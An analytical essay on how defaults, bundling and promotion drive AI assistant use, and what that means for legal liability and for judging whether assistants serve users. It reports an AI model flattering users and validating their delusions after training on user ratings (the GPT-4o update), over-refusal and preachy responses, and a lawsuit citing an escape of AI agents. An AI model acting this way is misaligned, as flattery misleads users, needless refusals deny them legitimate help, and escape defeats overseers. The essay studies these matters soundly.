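Limits on supplier push will do little to slow adoption where people want AI strongly. ChatGPT reached 100 million weekly users without being a default or part of a bundle, and when Italy blocked it, people looked for ways around the block. The demand that worries Amodei most comes from the labs themselves, which increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI. Axios reports that Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's internal code. Slowing this kind of use would take limits on development itself, such as the speed limits on AI research by AI that Amodei proposed in November, because rules about phone defaults or advertising wouldn't affect it.

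## Legal liability

Most limits on supplier push would need new rules, but injured people can sue under existing law. Someone who sues an AI company generally has to show that it broke a legal duty and that the breach harmed her. Why she started using the product may be central to her claim or irrelevant, depending on the legal grounds.

| Ground | What the two sides argue about | How much the cause of adoption matters |
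|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Whether the product was unreasonably dangerous | Little, unless the default is the dangerous feature |
| Failure to warn | Whether people received an adequate warning | Somewhat, because promotion can undo a warning |
| The user's own fault (a defense) | Whether she accepted the risk or was careless | A lot |
| Misleading conduct | Whether the company's message was likely to change people's decisions | It is close to the whole case |
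| Competition law | Whether the company's conduct kept customers from rivals | It is close to the whole case |

The details vary by country and, in the United States, by state.

### Defective design

American courts usually ask whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, or whether the company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Suppose two men suffer the same injury because an AI assistant told them to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. One downloaded the assistant, and the other found it on his new phone. Both have the same claim because the defect and the injury are the same.

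Push can still affect liability in two ways. First, the default setting may be part of the product's design. If a messaging app for children comes with a chatbot switched on, a lawyer could argue that leaving it off would have been the safer design. Second, push changes who the users are. A company that puts an assistant on every phone has to expect users who are very young, very ill or unfamiliar with chatbots, and it can't easily say that it designed the product for enthusiasts.

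The company's best defense is often that product liability law doesn't apply. Michelle Yeary, who writes for a blog by lawyers who defend drug and device makers, says the threshold issue is whether the thing that caused the harm is a "product" at all. A chatbot's answer is more like advice or speech than a faulty ladder. If the court treats the chatbot as a product, the company can argue that the chatbot's benefits outweigh its risks, and surveys of how much money people would accept to go without AI could support that argument.

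### Promotion that undoes a warning

A company can warn people about a danger and then advertise so heavily that they stop taking the warning seriously. American courts developed the overpromotion doctrine for drug companies that did this.

The main case concerned Chloromycetin, an antibiotic that could fatally damage the bone marrow. After Phyllis Stevens died, her family sued her doctor for prescribing it carelessly and the manufacturer, Parke, Davis, for overpromoting it. The Supreme Court of California described full-page advertisements in medical journals that omitted the side effects. Parke, Davis had also given doctors calendars and rulers printed with the drug's name and no warning. The doctor knew of the danger, but the court held in 1973 that his decision to prescribe the drug anyway was a foreseeable result of the promotion.

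In *Love v. Wolf*, an earlier case about the same drug, an appeals court ordered a new trial because of misconduct by the patient's lawyer. It still found enough evidence for a jury to decide whether the company's warning was adequate.

In *Sterling Drug v Yarrow*, the trial court found that the company's salesmen were the most effective way to warn doctors about its drug Aralen. Sterling argued on appeal that the law did not require the most effective method, but it lost. The same reasoning could apply to software. A company that can prompt every user to try an AI assistant can also show every user a warning, so it would struggle to claim that a sentence in its terms of service was the best warning it could give.

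Researchers could test whether an advertisement undoes a warning. In a hypothetical result, 40% of users check an assistant's medical answers if they see no warning, 60% if they see a warning, and 45% if they see both the warning and an advertisement that calls the assistant reliable. The advertisement has removed 15 of the 20 percentage points that the warning added. A company could reply that its own advertisements said nothing about reliability, or that it displayed the warning next to the answer, when people needed it.

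### The user's own choice

Companies often respond that the user chose the risk. In some cases, courts apply a doctrine called assumption of risk, which prevents a person who knowingly accepted a danger from recovering anything. More often, courts apply comparative fault, which reduces her compensation by her share of the blame. If she suffers $1 million of harm and a jury finds her 30% at fault, she gets $700,000.

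Turning an AI assistant on by default weakens the supplier's defense that the user knowingly accepted the risk, because a user who never noticed the setting did not knowingly accept anything. An employer's requirement to use the assistant weakens this defense further, but the supplier may be able to blame the employer instead of the employee.

Adopting a product and relying on it are separate decisions. A man may have an assistant only because it came with his phone, but if he then asks it about his chest pain instead of calling a doctor, the company can fairly point out that the default doesn't explain that decision. An experiment on defaults is better evidence about how people came to have a product than about how they came to depend on it. To determine how they came to depend on it, a court would need evidence about features that lengthen conversations or make the assistant seem trustworthy.

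For decades, tobacco companies argued in court that smokers had chosen to smoke, and juries often accepted this defense. In the 1990s, American states avoided it by suing for the cost of treating smokers, since the choice to smoke had not been theirs. *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021) compares the tobacco cases with those over opioid painkillers, in which cities, counties and states were again the main plaintiffs.

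### Misleading conduct and competition

Under European consumer law, a commercial practice is misleading if it deceives consumers and is likely to make the average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. This is why the share of informed subscribers who would have picked the Classic plan matters so much in the Australian and British cases over Copilot. A company's best evidence would be an experiment showing that people who clearly see every option still choose the option the company promoted.

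Competition authorities also have to consider what people would have used under other conditions, as they did before the orders against Google and Meta. American courts don't demand an exact answer in monopoly cases, because the conduct at issue often makes the alternative impossible to observe, and courts don't want a company to benefit from that uncertainty.

### Regressions in the opioid cases

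The closest precedent for calculating a push share in court comes from opioid litigation. More than 3,000 suits were filed against manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies, according to a decision published by the Rhode Island Judiciary. In many of them, plaintiffs accused manufacturers of persuading doctors, often through sales visits, that the drugs were safer than they were. The economist Meredith Rosenthal estimated how much this promotion had raised sales. She had also been an expert witness on the effect of promotion in a case over the diabetes drug Avandia in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania.

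A simple regression of this kind relates prescriptions in month t to the visits that doctors have received so far:

Qₜ = a + bSₜ + cXₜ + eₜ

Sₜ = (1 − d)Sₜ₋₁ + Vₜ

Q is the number of prescriptions and V is the number of sales visits that month. S is the accumulated stock of visits, which fades at the rate d as doctors forget. X stands for other influences, such as price, and e is the remaining noise. The economist sets V to zero and recalculates Q to find what would have happened without the visits.

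Suppose a company makes 100 visits a month, and the stock of their accumulated effect fades by 5% a month. The stock settles at 100 ÷ 0.05, or 2,000. If each unit of stock adds 20 prescriptions a month, the visits account for 40,000 prescriptions a month. If doctors write 100,000 a month in total, the push share for this channel is 40%.

A federal judge in Ohio considered such evidence in the first group of cases, brought by two counties. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Opinion and Order Regarding Defendants' Summary Judgment Motions on Causation* (2019), Rosenthal concluded that the manufacturers' combined promotion since 1995 was "a substantial contributing factor" to the increase in opioid use there. Another economist, Jonathan Gruber, found that national shipments of prescription opioids grew by more than 500% between 1997 and 2016. The plaintiffs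 also used the companies' own documents, including a Teva marketing plan that described some of the company's programs as highly effective at increasing prescriptions.

Defendants objected that companies send salesmen to doctors who already prescribe a lot, so visits and prescriptions can rise together even if the visits have no effect. They also argued that sales may have grown because doctors had come to take pain more seriously. A marketing professor testified at a trial in California that rising sales alone do not show that misleading marketing caused them (Field, *Opioid Rx Rise Can't Be Pinned Only On Ads, Prof Says*, 2021). In the same year, another defense witness said there was no evidence that promotion increases opioid use (Daily Journal, *No evidence promotion increases opioid use, economist testifies*, 2021).

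I think the most serious objection is that a regression on sales visits counts honest visits along with dishonest ones, and advertising a legal drug is not unlawful in itself. If half the visits in the invented example were honest, a simple calculation would halve the unlawful share to 20%.

Even that could be too high. *The Detailing Margin* (Staiger, Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) linked Purdue Pharma's records of sales visits to the prescriptions of Massachusetts doctors from 2006 to 2018. High exposure to visits raised prescriptions of Purdue's opioids by 11% and patients' opioid use by 4%, but the effect on prescribing leveled off beyond moderate exposure. If a doctor's response has leveled off, removing half of the sales visits to her may change her prescribing very little, because the other half would have been enough to persuade her.

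An increase of 11% means that about 10% of those doctors' Purdue prescriptions (11 ÷ 111) were due to high exposure. Because the comparison is between doctors who received different amounts of opioid marketing, it misses any effect the marketing had on all of them, such as a general change in what the profession considered safe. A regression on national totals can include that change, but it may also attribute unrelated trends to marketing.

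### How the courts responded

The Ohio judge allowed Rosenthal's testimony. The manufacturers argued that it did not sufficiently link their allegedly deceptive practices to the counties' losses, but he held that this was a reason for a jury to give the testimony less weight, not a reason to exclude it. He did stop some other experts from testifying that marketing had increased sales, according to *Judge Limits Opioid MDL Experts On Compliance, Marketing* (Field, 2019).

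He also rejected the argument that the counties had to trace particular prescriptions to particular companies. Under Ohio law, a plaintiff harmed by several wrongdoers must show that each was a substantial factor. The defendants must then show how the harm can be divided. In the invented phone test, where two push channels overlapped, the default added 12 points of use, advertising added 8, and another 10 appeared only when both were present. If two companies had wrongfully caused harm in a similar way, such a rule would require them to show how to divide the 10 points, and the injured person could recover even if no economist could do so.

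The judge decided only that a jury could find for the counties. Most of the remaining defendants settled in October 2019, just before the trial was due to start, so no jury evaluated Rosenthal's estimates in that case.

Courts elsewhere disagreed about the public nuisance claims that many plaintiffs brought. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. Oklahoma's highest court rejected such a claim in 2021. A West Virginia court declined to follow it and noted that at least 22 states had found similar claims viable (West Virginia Judiciary's *Amended Pretrial Rulings Order* (2022)). At the trial there, the state's lawyer reminded a defense economist, Sean Nicholson, that a judge had called his opinions "speculative and unreliable", and Nicholson said he respectfully disagreed (West Virginia Record's *State attorney grills economist who said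 opioid marketing caused no harm*).

In the California case, the judge ruled for the drug companies later in 2021. He found that the plaintiffs had not shown how many of the extra prescriptions were medically inappropriate. An AI company could similarly argue that even if a default doubled the number of people who use an assistant, the extra use might be mostly harmless or helpful.

AI companies have much better data than the economists who studied the opioid crisis did. Many software companies constantly run randomized tests on their users. If a court ordered a company to hand over the results, nobody would need to estimate the effect from national trends.

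### From a share to one person's claim

In most civil cases, the claimant must show that her version is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. The push share can therefore decide a case when there is no other evidence about the person. In the invented phone test, the default accounted for 55% of weekly use compared with an active choice during setup, and for 35% compared with a choice after a two-week trial. A court that knew only that someone used the assistant every week would find that the default probably caused her use if it relied on the 55% figure, and that it probably did not if it relied on the 35% figure.

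The first figure usually fits the legal question better, because the court asks what would have happened if the company had not switched the assistant on. In that case, even the people who came to like it would never have started using it. But the court could choose the second figure if it thought the company should have offered a trial.

This rule produces abrupt results. Suppose 1,000 users each suffer $10,000 of harm. All of them could recover, for a total of $10 million, if the default accounts for 55% of use, but none could if it accounts for 35%. A state that sued over the total harm might instead recover 55% or 35% of it, which would match the evidence better.

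Evidence about an individual would usually change the odds that they would have turned on the assistant themselves. A woman who already paid for another chatbot probably would have, while a man who had never opened his phone's settings probably would not.

### Suits against chatbot makers

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the app's design had made him dependent on a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

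The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and that features such as its memory and its agreeable manner had deepened his reliance on it. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said he had broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's permission, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

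Similar suits have multiplied. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports another mother's claim that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families and users, announced three new suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI the same week. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated their suits and that many of the accusations resemble those Meta settled in August.

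Evidence about defaults and bundles helps little in most of these cases, because people usually find ChatGPT or Character.AI for themselves and the families' claims are about what happened afterward. The most useful evidence would be a company's own tests of features that prolong conversations. If users with a feature averaged 60 minutes a day with the chatbot and users without it averaged 40, the feature would account for a third of the first group's time. That result would still not show that the extra 20 minutes harmed any particular person.

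Placement would matter more in a case about an assistant that a platform had added to an app children already used for something else. A parent can refuse to let a child download a chatbot, but may not realize that an update has added one.

The defense has two strong arguments. The first is that suicide has many causes, and someone already in distress may have talked to a chatbot more because of it. The second is that chatbots may have helped other people in distress, who never appear in a lawsuit. Both arguments are weaker if a company's records show that it knew of a safer design and rejected it to keep people talking.

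### The social media trials

The 2026 trials over social media addiction have raised the same conflict between design and choice. On March 25, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million.

The plaintiff's case concerned how the companies had built their services to keep people using them. Suing over design has a legal advantage because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post. It also answers the argument that users choose to spend time on the apps, because if a design makes it hard for a child to stop, the hours she spends are poor evidence that she wanted to spend them. The verdict means that jurors did not accept the plaintiff's decision to keep using the apps as a complete defense.

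Meta and YouTube asked for a new trial or a judgment in their favor despite the verdict in a social media addiction case (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026)). The judge refused in June (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)), and by mid-July both companies were appealing (NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026)).

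A second trial in Los Angeles was going to combine the cases of two teenagers. Their complaints also concerned design features, such as endless scrolling, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*. TikTok and YouTube settled weeks in advance, Meta settled at the end of October, and Snap settled on November 2, the week opening statements were due. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, quotes a critic of Snap who thinks the company feared what its internal documents would reveal. A company may also settle a case it expects to win, if losing would encourage thousands of other claims.

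Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns against celebrating the verdicts. Caution is reasonable because design and content are hard to separate. Endless scrolling doesn't keep people on an app full of dull videos, so a verdict about scrolling may partly punish a platform for showing things people want to see. A randomized test could help here too. If people spent much less time on the app without endless scrolling, even with the same videos, the design would be responsible for the difference.

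A chatbot company is less able to use this defense because its own model writes the replies. But it can argue that those replies are speech, which American courts protect strongly.

### The suit to stop frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco under a California law that forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They ask the court to halt development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July escape of OpenAI's agents, then quotes the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,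 Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the complaint calls unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. As of mid-November, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

The push share has almost no bearing on the main claim, which is about danger to the public, including people who never used AI.

User demand could still matter to the companies' defense. When California courts decide whether a practice is unfair, they sometimes weigh its usefulness against its harm. The companies could cite the $172 billion a year that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate AI is worth to American users. But that estimate covers tools people already have, and the nonprofits want to stop the development of more advanced ones, so a halt might leave most of that value intact.

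A stronger defense is that a court should not decide whether to stop a whole industry, because legislatures usually make the trade-offs involved. A company could also argue that a warning about future risk does not amount to breaking the law today.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union updated its 1985 rules on defective products in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI, which largely settles whether a chatbot is a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

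ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. The article gives the example of JPMorgan, whose customers bear the losses its AI agent causes.

Liability under the directive depends on whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, so how they came to use it matters little. A company can be liable even for software it gives away, because the directive also covers free products that it supplies as part of its business. But promotion is relevant, because courts consider how the company presented the product.

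Bundling can affect who is liable. If a phone maker builds a defective assistant into its phones, an injured person may be able to claim against both the phone maker and the assistant's supplier. If she downloaded the same assistant herself, the phone maker is much less likely to be responsible. Evidence that the assistant came with the phone can therefore add a defendant, even when it doesn't help prove the defect.

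Companies keep some defenses. A court can reduce compensation if the injured person's own carelessness contributed to the harm, though a default or mandate would again help the claimant here. A company may also be able to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers might use this argument often, but it would be harder to make if they had published warnings about that risk.

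The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove when AI is involved, but it withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules to fill the gaps. By October 2026, the centrist parties were divided over whether to revive AI liability rules. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a Green member said defective AI should no more be excused as innovation than an exploding phone charger would be.

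## Alignment to user interests

A legal product can still do little good for its users. The easiest argument that an AI assistant serves people well is that they keep using it. This argument requires no study because suppliers already count their users.

The argument goes from use to preference (she uses the assistant, so she must want it) and then from preference to interest (she wants it, so it must be good for her). Supplier push invalidates the first step. A phone owner who has never opened the settings may use the default assistant without preferring it, and so may an employee who pads her queries to meet a usage target. The second step can fail even without supplier push. Someone offered a fair choice between a flattering assistant and a blunt one can pick the flattering one, then lose a friend by following its advice.

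A person's "interest" can mean what she would want for herself after calm reflection, or how well her life goes in terms of her health, work and friendships. Researchers have measured both, and the two can differ.

### Two selves in one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved them and want more, or may hope somebody will take the bowl away, so a well-meaning host can make things worse by refilling it.

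Their model divides each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. They wrote it for feeds of posts and videos, but it also fits a chat with an assistant if we treat each exchange as one item. After every exchange, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, in which case the user continues without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue.

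The reflective self gets an average value v from each exchange while it is still interested, and its interest survives each exchange with probability q. Every exchange also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. The expected number of exchanges, T, and the expected net value to the reflective self, S, are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with q covers the exchanges she wanted, and the part with p covers those that follow after she has got what she wanted. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

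Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. A company then changes its assistant in various ways:

| Version of the assistant | q | p | Exchanges per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Useful for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More tempting still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Making the assistant useful for longer lengthens the session from 5 exchanges to 8, and so does making it more tempting. A company that measures success by counting exchanges would rate the two changes equally, although the user gains 3 from the first and loses 3 from the second.

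If the company keeps raising p, sessions grow to 10 exchanges, at which point the user gets nothing out of them. At a p of 0.9 she would have 14 exchanges and end up 4 worse off, so her reflective self stops opening the app. The company sees use rise steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people announcing that they are deleting an account they used constantly.

The user is protected because she decides whether to start. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people don't make this decision when they come across a platform's content embedded somewhere else. An assistant that opens by itself in a messaging app could bypass the decision in the same way. The user who would have stayed away now has her 14 exchanges and loses 4. Supply push can therefore both hide what people prefer and remove the point at which they would have said no.

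One limit of the model is that temptation and value often rise together. A funny assistant is both harder to leave and more enjoyable, so longer sessions can be good for people up to a point. The model also assumes that users forecast their own behavior correctly. Finally, it judges users' interests by what they prefer on reflection, which not everyone would accept, because people may enjoy an hour of idle chat but undervalue that pleasure when they reflect on it.

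### Use that people would not choose in advance

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure this kind of gap for social media in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 39%. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, apparently because using the apps less had weakened the habit.

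A separately chosen random group could set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits low enough to restrict their use and kept them to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks. People who trusted themselves to stop using an app when they wanted to would have little reason to pay for limits.

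Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model to both results and estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems. This is more than the 22-minute reduction from limits alone because using the apps more now strengthens the habit of using them later.

The 31% is not a push share, because participants opened these apps without a manager counting their sessions, and most would probably have kept the apps if made to choose. A product can have a push share close to zero and still get almost a third of its use from people who would have chosen in advance to use it less.

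The product may still be good for its users overall. *Digital addiction*, a later review of the evidence by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), puts the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. It also cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. Lapses of self-control affected participants unevenly, adding less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

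These figures come from volunteers who joined the study in the first year of the pandemic and were guided through setting limits during their surveys. Weighting the sample to resemble the country raised the estimate, so 31% may be too low for Americans in general. Applying it to AI assistants would still be a mistake, because many people open an assistant to finish a task, which has an end, unlike a feed.

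### The flattering update

An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is a clear case of an AI company mistaking what people liked for what was good for them. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

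OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Developers train a model partly by rewarding answers that score well on various signals, and OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Before the launch, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

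The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes a harsher New York Times investigation. The version that won in testing, labeled "HH", did well because people came back more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The newspaper also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though nobody knows how many of them would have had one anyway.

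Most of the people in those tests had presumably chosen to use ChatGPT, so supplier push does not explain the mistake. They preferred the update, at least at first, and OpenAI treated their preference as enough.

Controlled experiments have since found the same pattern. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers then had 800 participants talk to either a sycophantic assistant or a more balanced one about a quarrel from their own lives.

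Participants who talked to the sycophantic assistant rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. The effects on judgment were larger in a second experiment, in which 804 people read about invented quarrels where most outside readers had judged the user wrong.

Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended just after a chat and did not check whether they later apologized. Participants who discussed a real quarrel may also have been right, in which case encouragement did no harm. But participants also rated flattering answers higher in the invented quarrels, where those answers were probably worse advice.

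### Four weeks with a friendly assistant

People who use AI for company may be especially likely to want something that does them little good. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) tested this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to an assistant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the assistant, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity. The typical model released in 2025 fell on the warm side of their scale.

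In the first conversation, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Yet people with warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, and that gap widened over the month, even as they came to feel less understood by the assistant. They did not find the assistant more helpful. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

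Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and Kirk and colleagues think the two had begun to diverge. The evidence is suggestive but not alarming. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people are often sorry when something ends. A lack of benefit is also not the same as harm. The trial assigned short chats to people who had not asked for a companion, so it provides little evidence about people who seek one out and talk to it for hours.

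### When users object

Some GPT-4o users strongly disagreed that they were better off without it. OpenAI removed the model when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 of the posts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it, often for work. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Another compared the company to a "tyrant parent".

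OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure understates demand. Only paying subscribers could pick a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If they still made up a little over 4% of users, as in mid-2025, 0.1% of all users was roughly 2% of those who could choose.

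Users also had to choose GPT-4o over the default. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that since September 2025, ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model regardless of which one the user had selected. Someone who wanted GPT-4o for those conversations therefore had less reason to keep selecting it. Even so, 2% a day is a small minority.

The protest is good evidence of what these users preferred, but weaker evidence about users in general, since the posts in Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts. It also doesn't show where the preference came from. Wu calculates that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, which means many people got to know it because OpenAI had selected it for them.

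The protesters' complaint is a form of the argument from user choice. A company that overrides people's choices, supposedly for their own good, is being paternalistic, and it may be a worse judge of their good than they are. It also has its own financial interest in retiring old models, which cost money to keep running. And it can be too cautious. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals" and "preachy responses".

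This reply is strong against a company that removes what people like, but weaker against the social media experiment, in which participants set their own limits. Before the study, about 42% of them did not want to change how much they used their phones, and they could leave the limits alone. Some participants could extend a limit after waiting two, five or 20 minutes. Such a delay leaves the decision with the user but makes it harder to act on impulse. Allcott and colleagues favor such tools because they suit people who want very different amounts of help.

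Flattery is a harder case, because a person who believes the praise has no reason to ask for protection from it. The developer can't avoid deciding for her, because it has to give the assistant some default manner of speaking. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says, of a time when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, that "a single default can't capture every preference". Letting ratings determine that default is also the developer's decision. Respect for the user's choices can't be the only consideration, because if the assistant talks someone out of an apology she owes a friend, the friend is affected too.

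### When push enters the training signal

Ratings and usage also influence the next version of a product. If a company treats continued use as approval, it counts people who stay because the product is the default as satisfied customers.

In the hypothetical test of a phone assistant, people who had never changed the setting accounted for 14 of the 40 percentage points of weekly use. A company that treated weekly use as approval would record 100% approval among its users, although only 65% approved.

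That error alone might do no damage to training, which depends on comparing one version with another. If the inactive users responded to every version in the same way, they would cancel out. But they may respond differently from everyone else. Suppose version A answers the question and stops, while version B opens by itself and keeps suggesting things to ask. These are the shares who come back the next week:

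| | Users who want the assistant (65%) | Inactive users (35%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 80% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Version B | 75% | 60% | 69.8% |

Version B wins by about 7 points, although the people who want the assistant are less likely to return to it. If s is the share of inactive users, the measured gain from B is

−5 × (1 − s) + 30 × s

which is positive whenever s is above one in seven. The company then trains its next model to behave like B, so a default that caught the inactive users makes the product worse for the people who chose it. The higher figures may also persuade the company that demand is growing and that it should put the assistant in more places.

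No public evidence appears to show that a default has distorted a company's training in this way. The user signal OpenAI described was ratings, which people who ignore an assistant are unlikely to give. Return rates are much more exposed to this distortion, and The Decoder reports that they had become ChatGPT's main measure of success. Figures from workplaces with usage targets would be even more distorted, because queries made only to meet a target look like loyal use.

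Removing the inactive users would fix only the inference from use to preference. The remaining users can still favor a version for its immediate appeal. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a company that tested only first conversations would have overestimated the lasting advantage of a warm assistant almost threefold.

### Advertising in assistants

Advertising separates the person who uses an assistant from the company that pays for it. An accountant who asks for the best invoicing software wants a good answer, while the advertiser wants her to buy its product. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Google have both put ads in their AI products and that Anthropic has not.

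In one model, a company decides, for each question from a non-subscriber, whether to include an ad in the answer. An ad earns money now but makes the user less likely to come back and eventually subscribe. The company does best to show the ad only if it earns more than the future revenue it puts at risk.

Suppose an ad earns 4 cents and a subscriber is worth $100. If showing a keen user one more ad lowers her chance of subscribing by 0.1 percentage points, the ad costs the company 10 cents on average, so the company doesn't show it. The company does show an ad every time to a user who would never subscribe or leave, because doing so costs it nothing.

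In the model, stronger competition reduces advertising because annoyed users can switch to a competitor. In a simulation of 500 users, a company that put ads in every answer made more money early on but lost users and gained fewer subscribers. This suggests companies have some reason to limit ads.

The restraint only protects people who might leave, though. Zhang and colleagues did not study defaults, but their rule implies that a company risks little by showing more ads to people who keep a default assistant through inattention, since they will not react to a better rival. Users brought in by supplier push would then get the worst version of the product.

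The model also assumes that seeing many ads can make people more willing to subscribe. If so, subscribers would be paying partly to avoid ads the company added, and their payments would overstate how much they value the assistant itself.

Subscriptions make the user the payer again, but they don't fully align the company's interests with the user's. An advertising business gains when sessions get longer, while a subscription business gains when people renew, including those who forgot to cancel. Zhang and colleagues ask which policy earns the company the most, so their results don't show which is best for users.

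Users complain about both advertising and subscription prices. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) used software to classify 17,012 app store reviews of six assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Among reviews about advertising, 91% were negative, compared with 73% of those about subscription prices. People who don't mind ads rarely write reviews to say so, so these figures don't measure how many users object to ads or whether users would rather see ads or pay. A company could learn which they prefer by offering the same assistant either with ads or for a fee, and making both options equally easy to choose.

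### Better measures than use

Several measures are less affected by supplier push, by users' impulses, or by both. Each has drawbacks, and a company that wanted a good result could game any of them.

| Measure | Cost | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings after a delay | Results take weeks, and many people don't answer | Survey only the people who stayed |
| Use after an active choice | The company loses users, and the question interrupts people | Make "on" the brighter button, or ask again until people agree |
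| Choices after a reminder of goals | Users have to state their goals, and may then use the product less | Suggest goals so vague that any use meets them |
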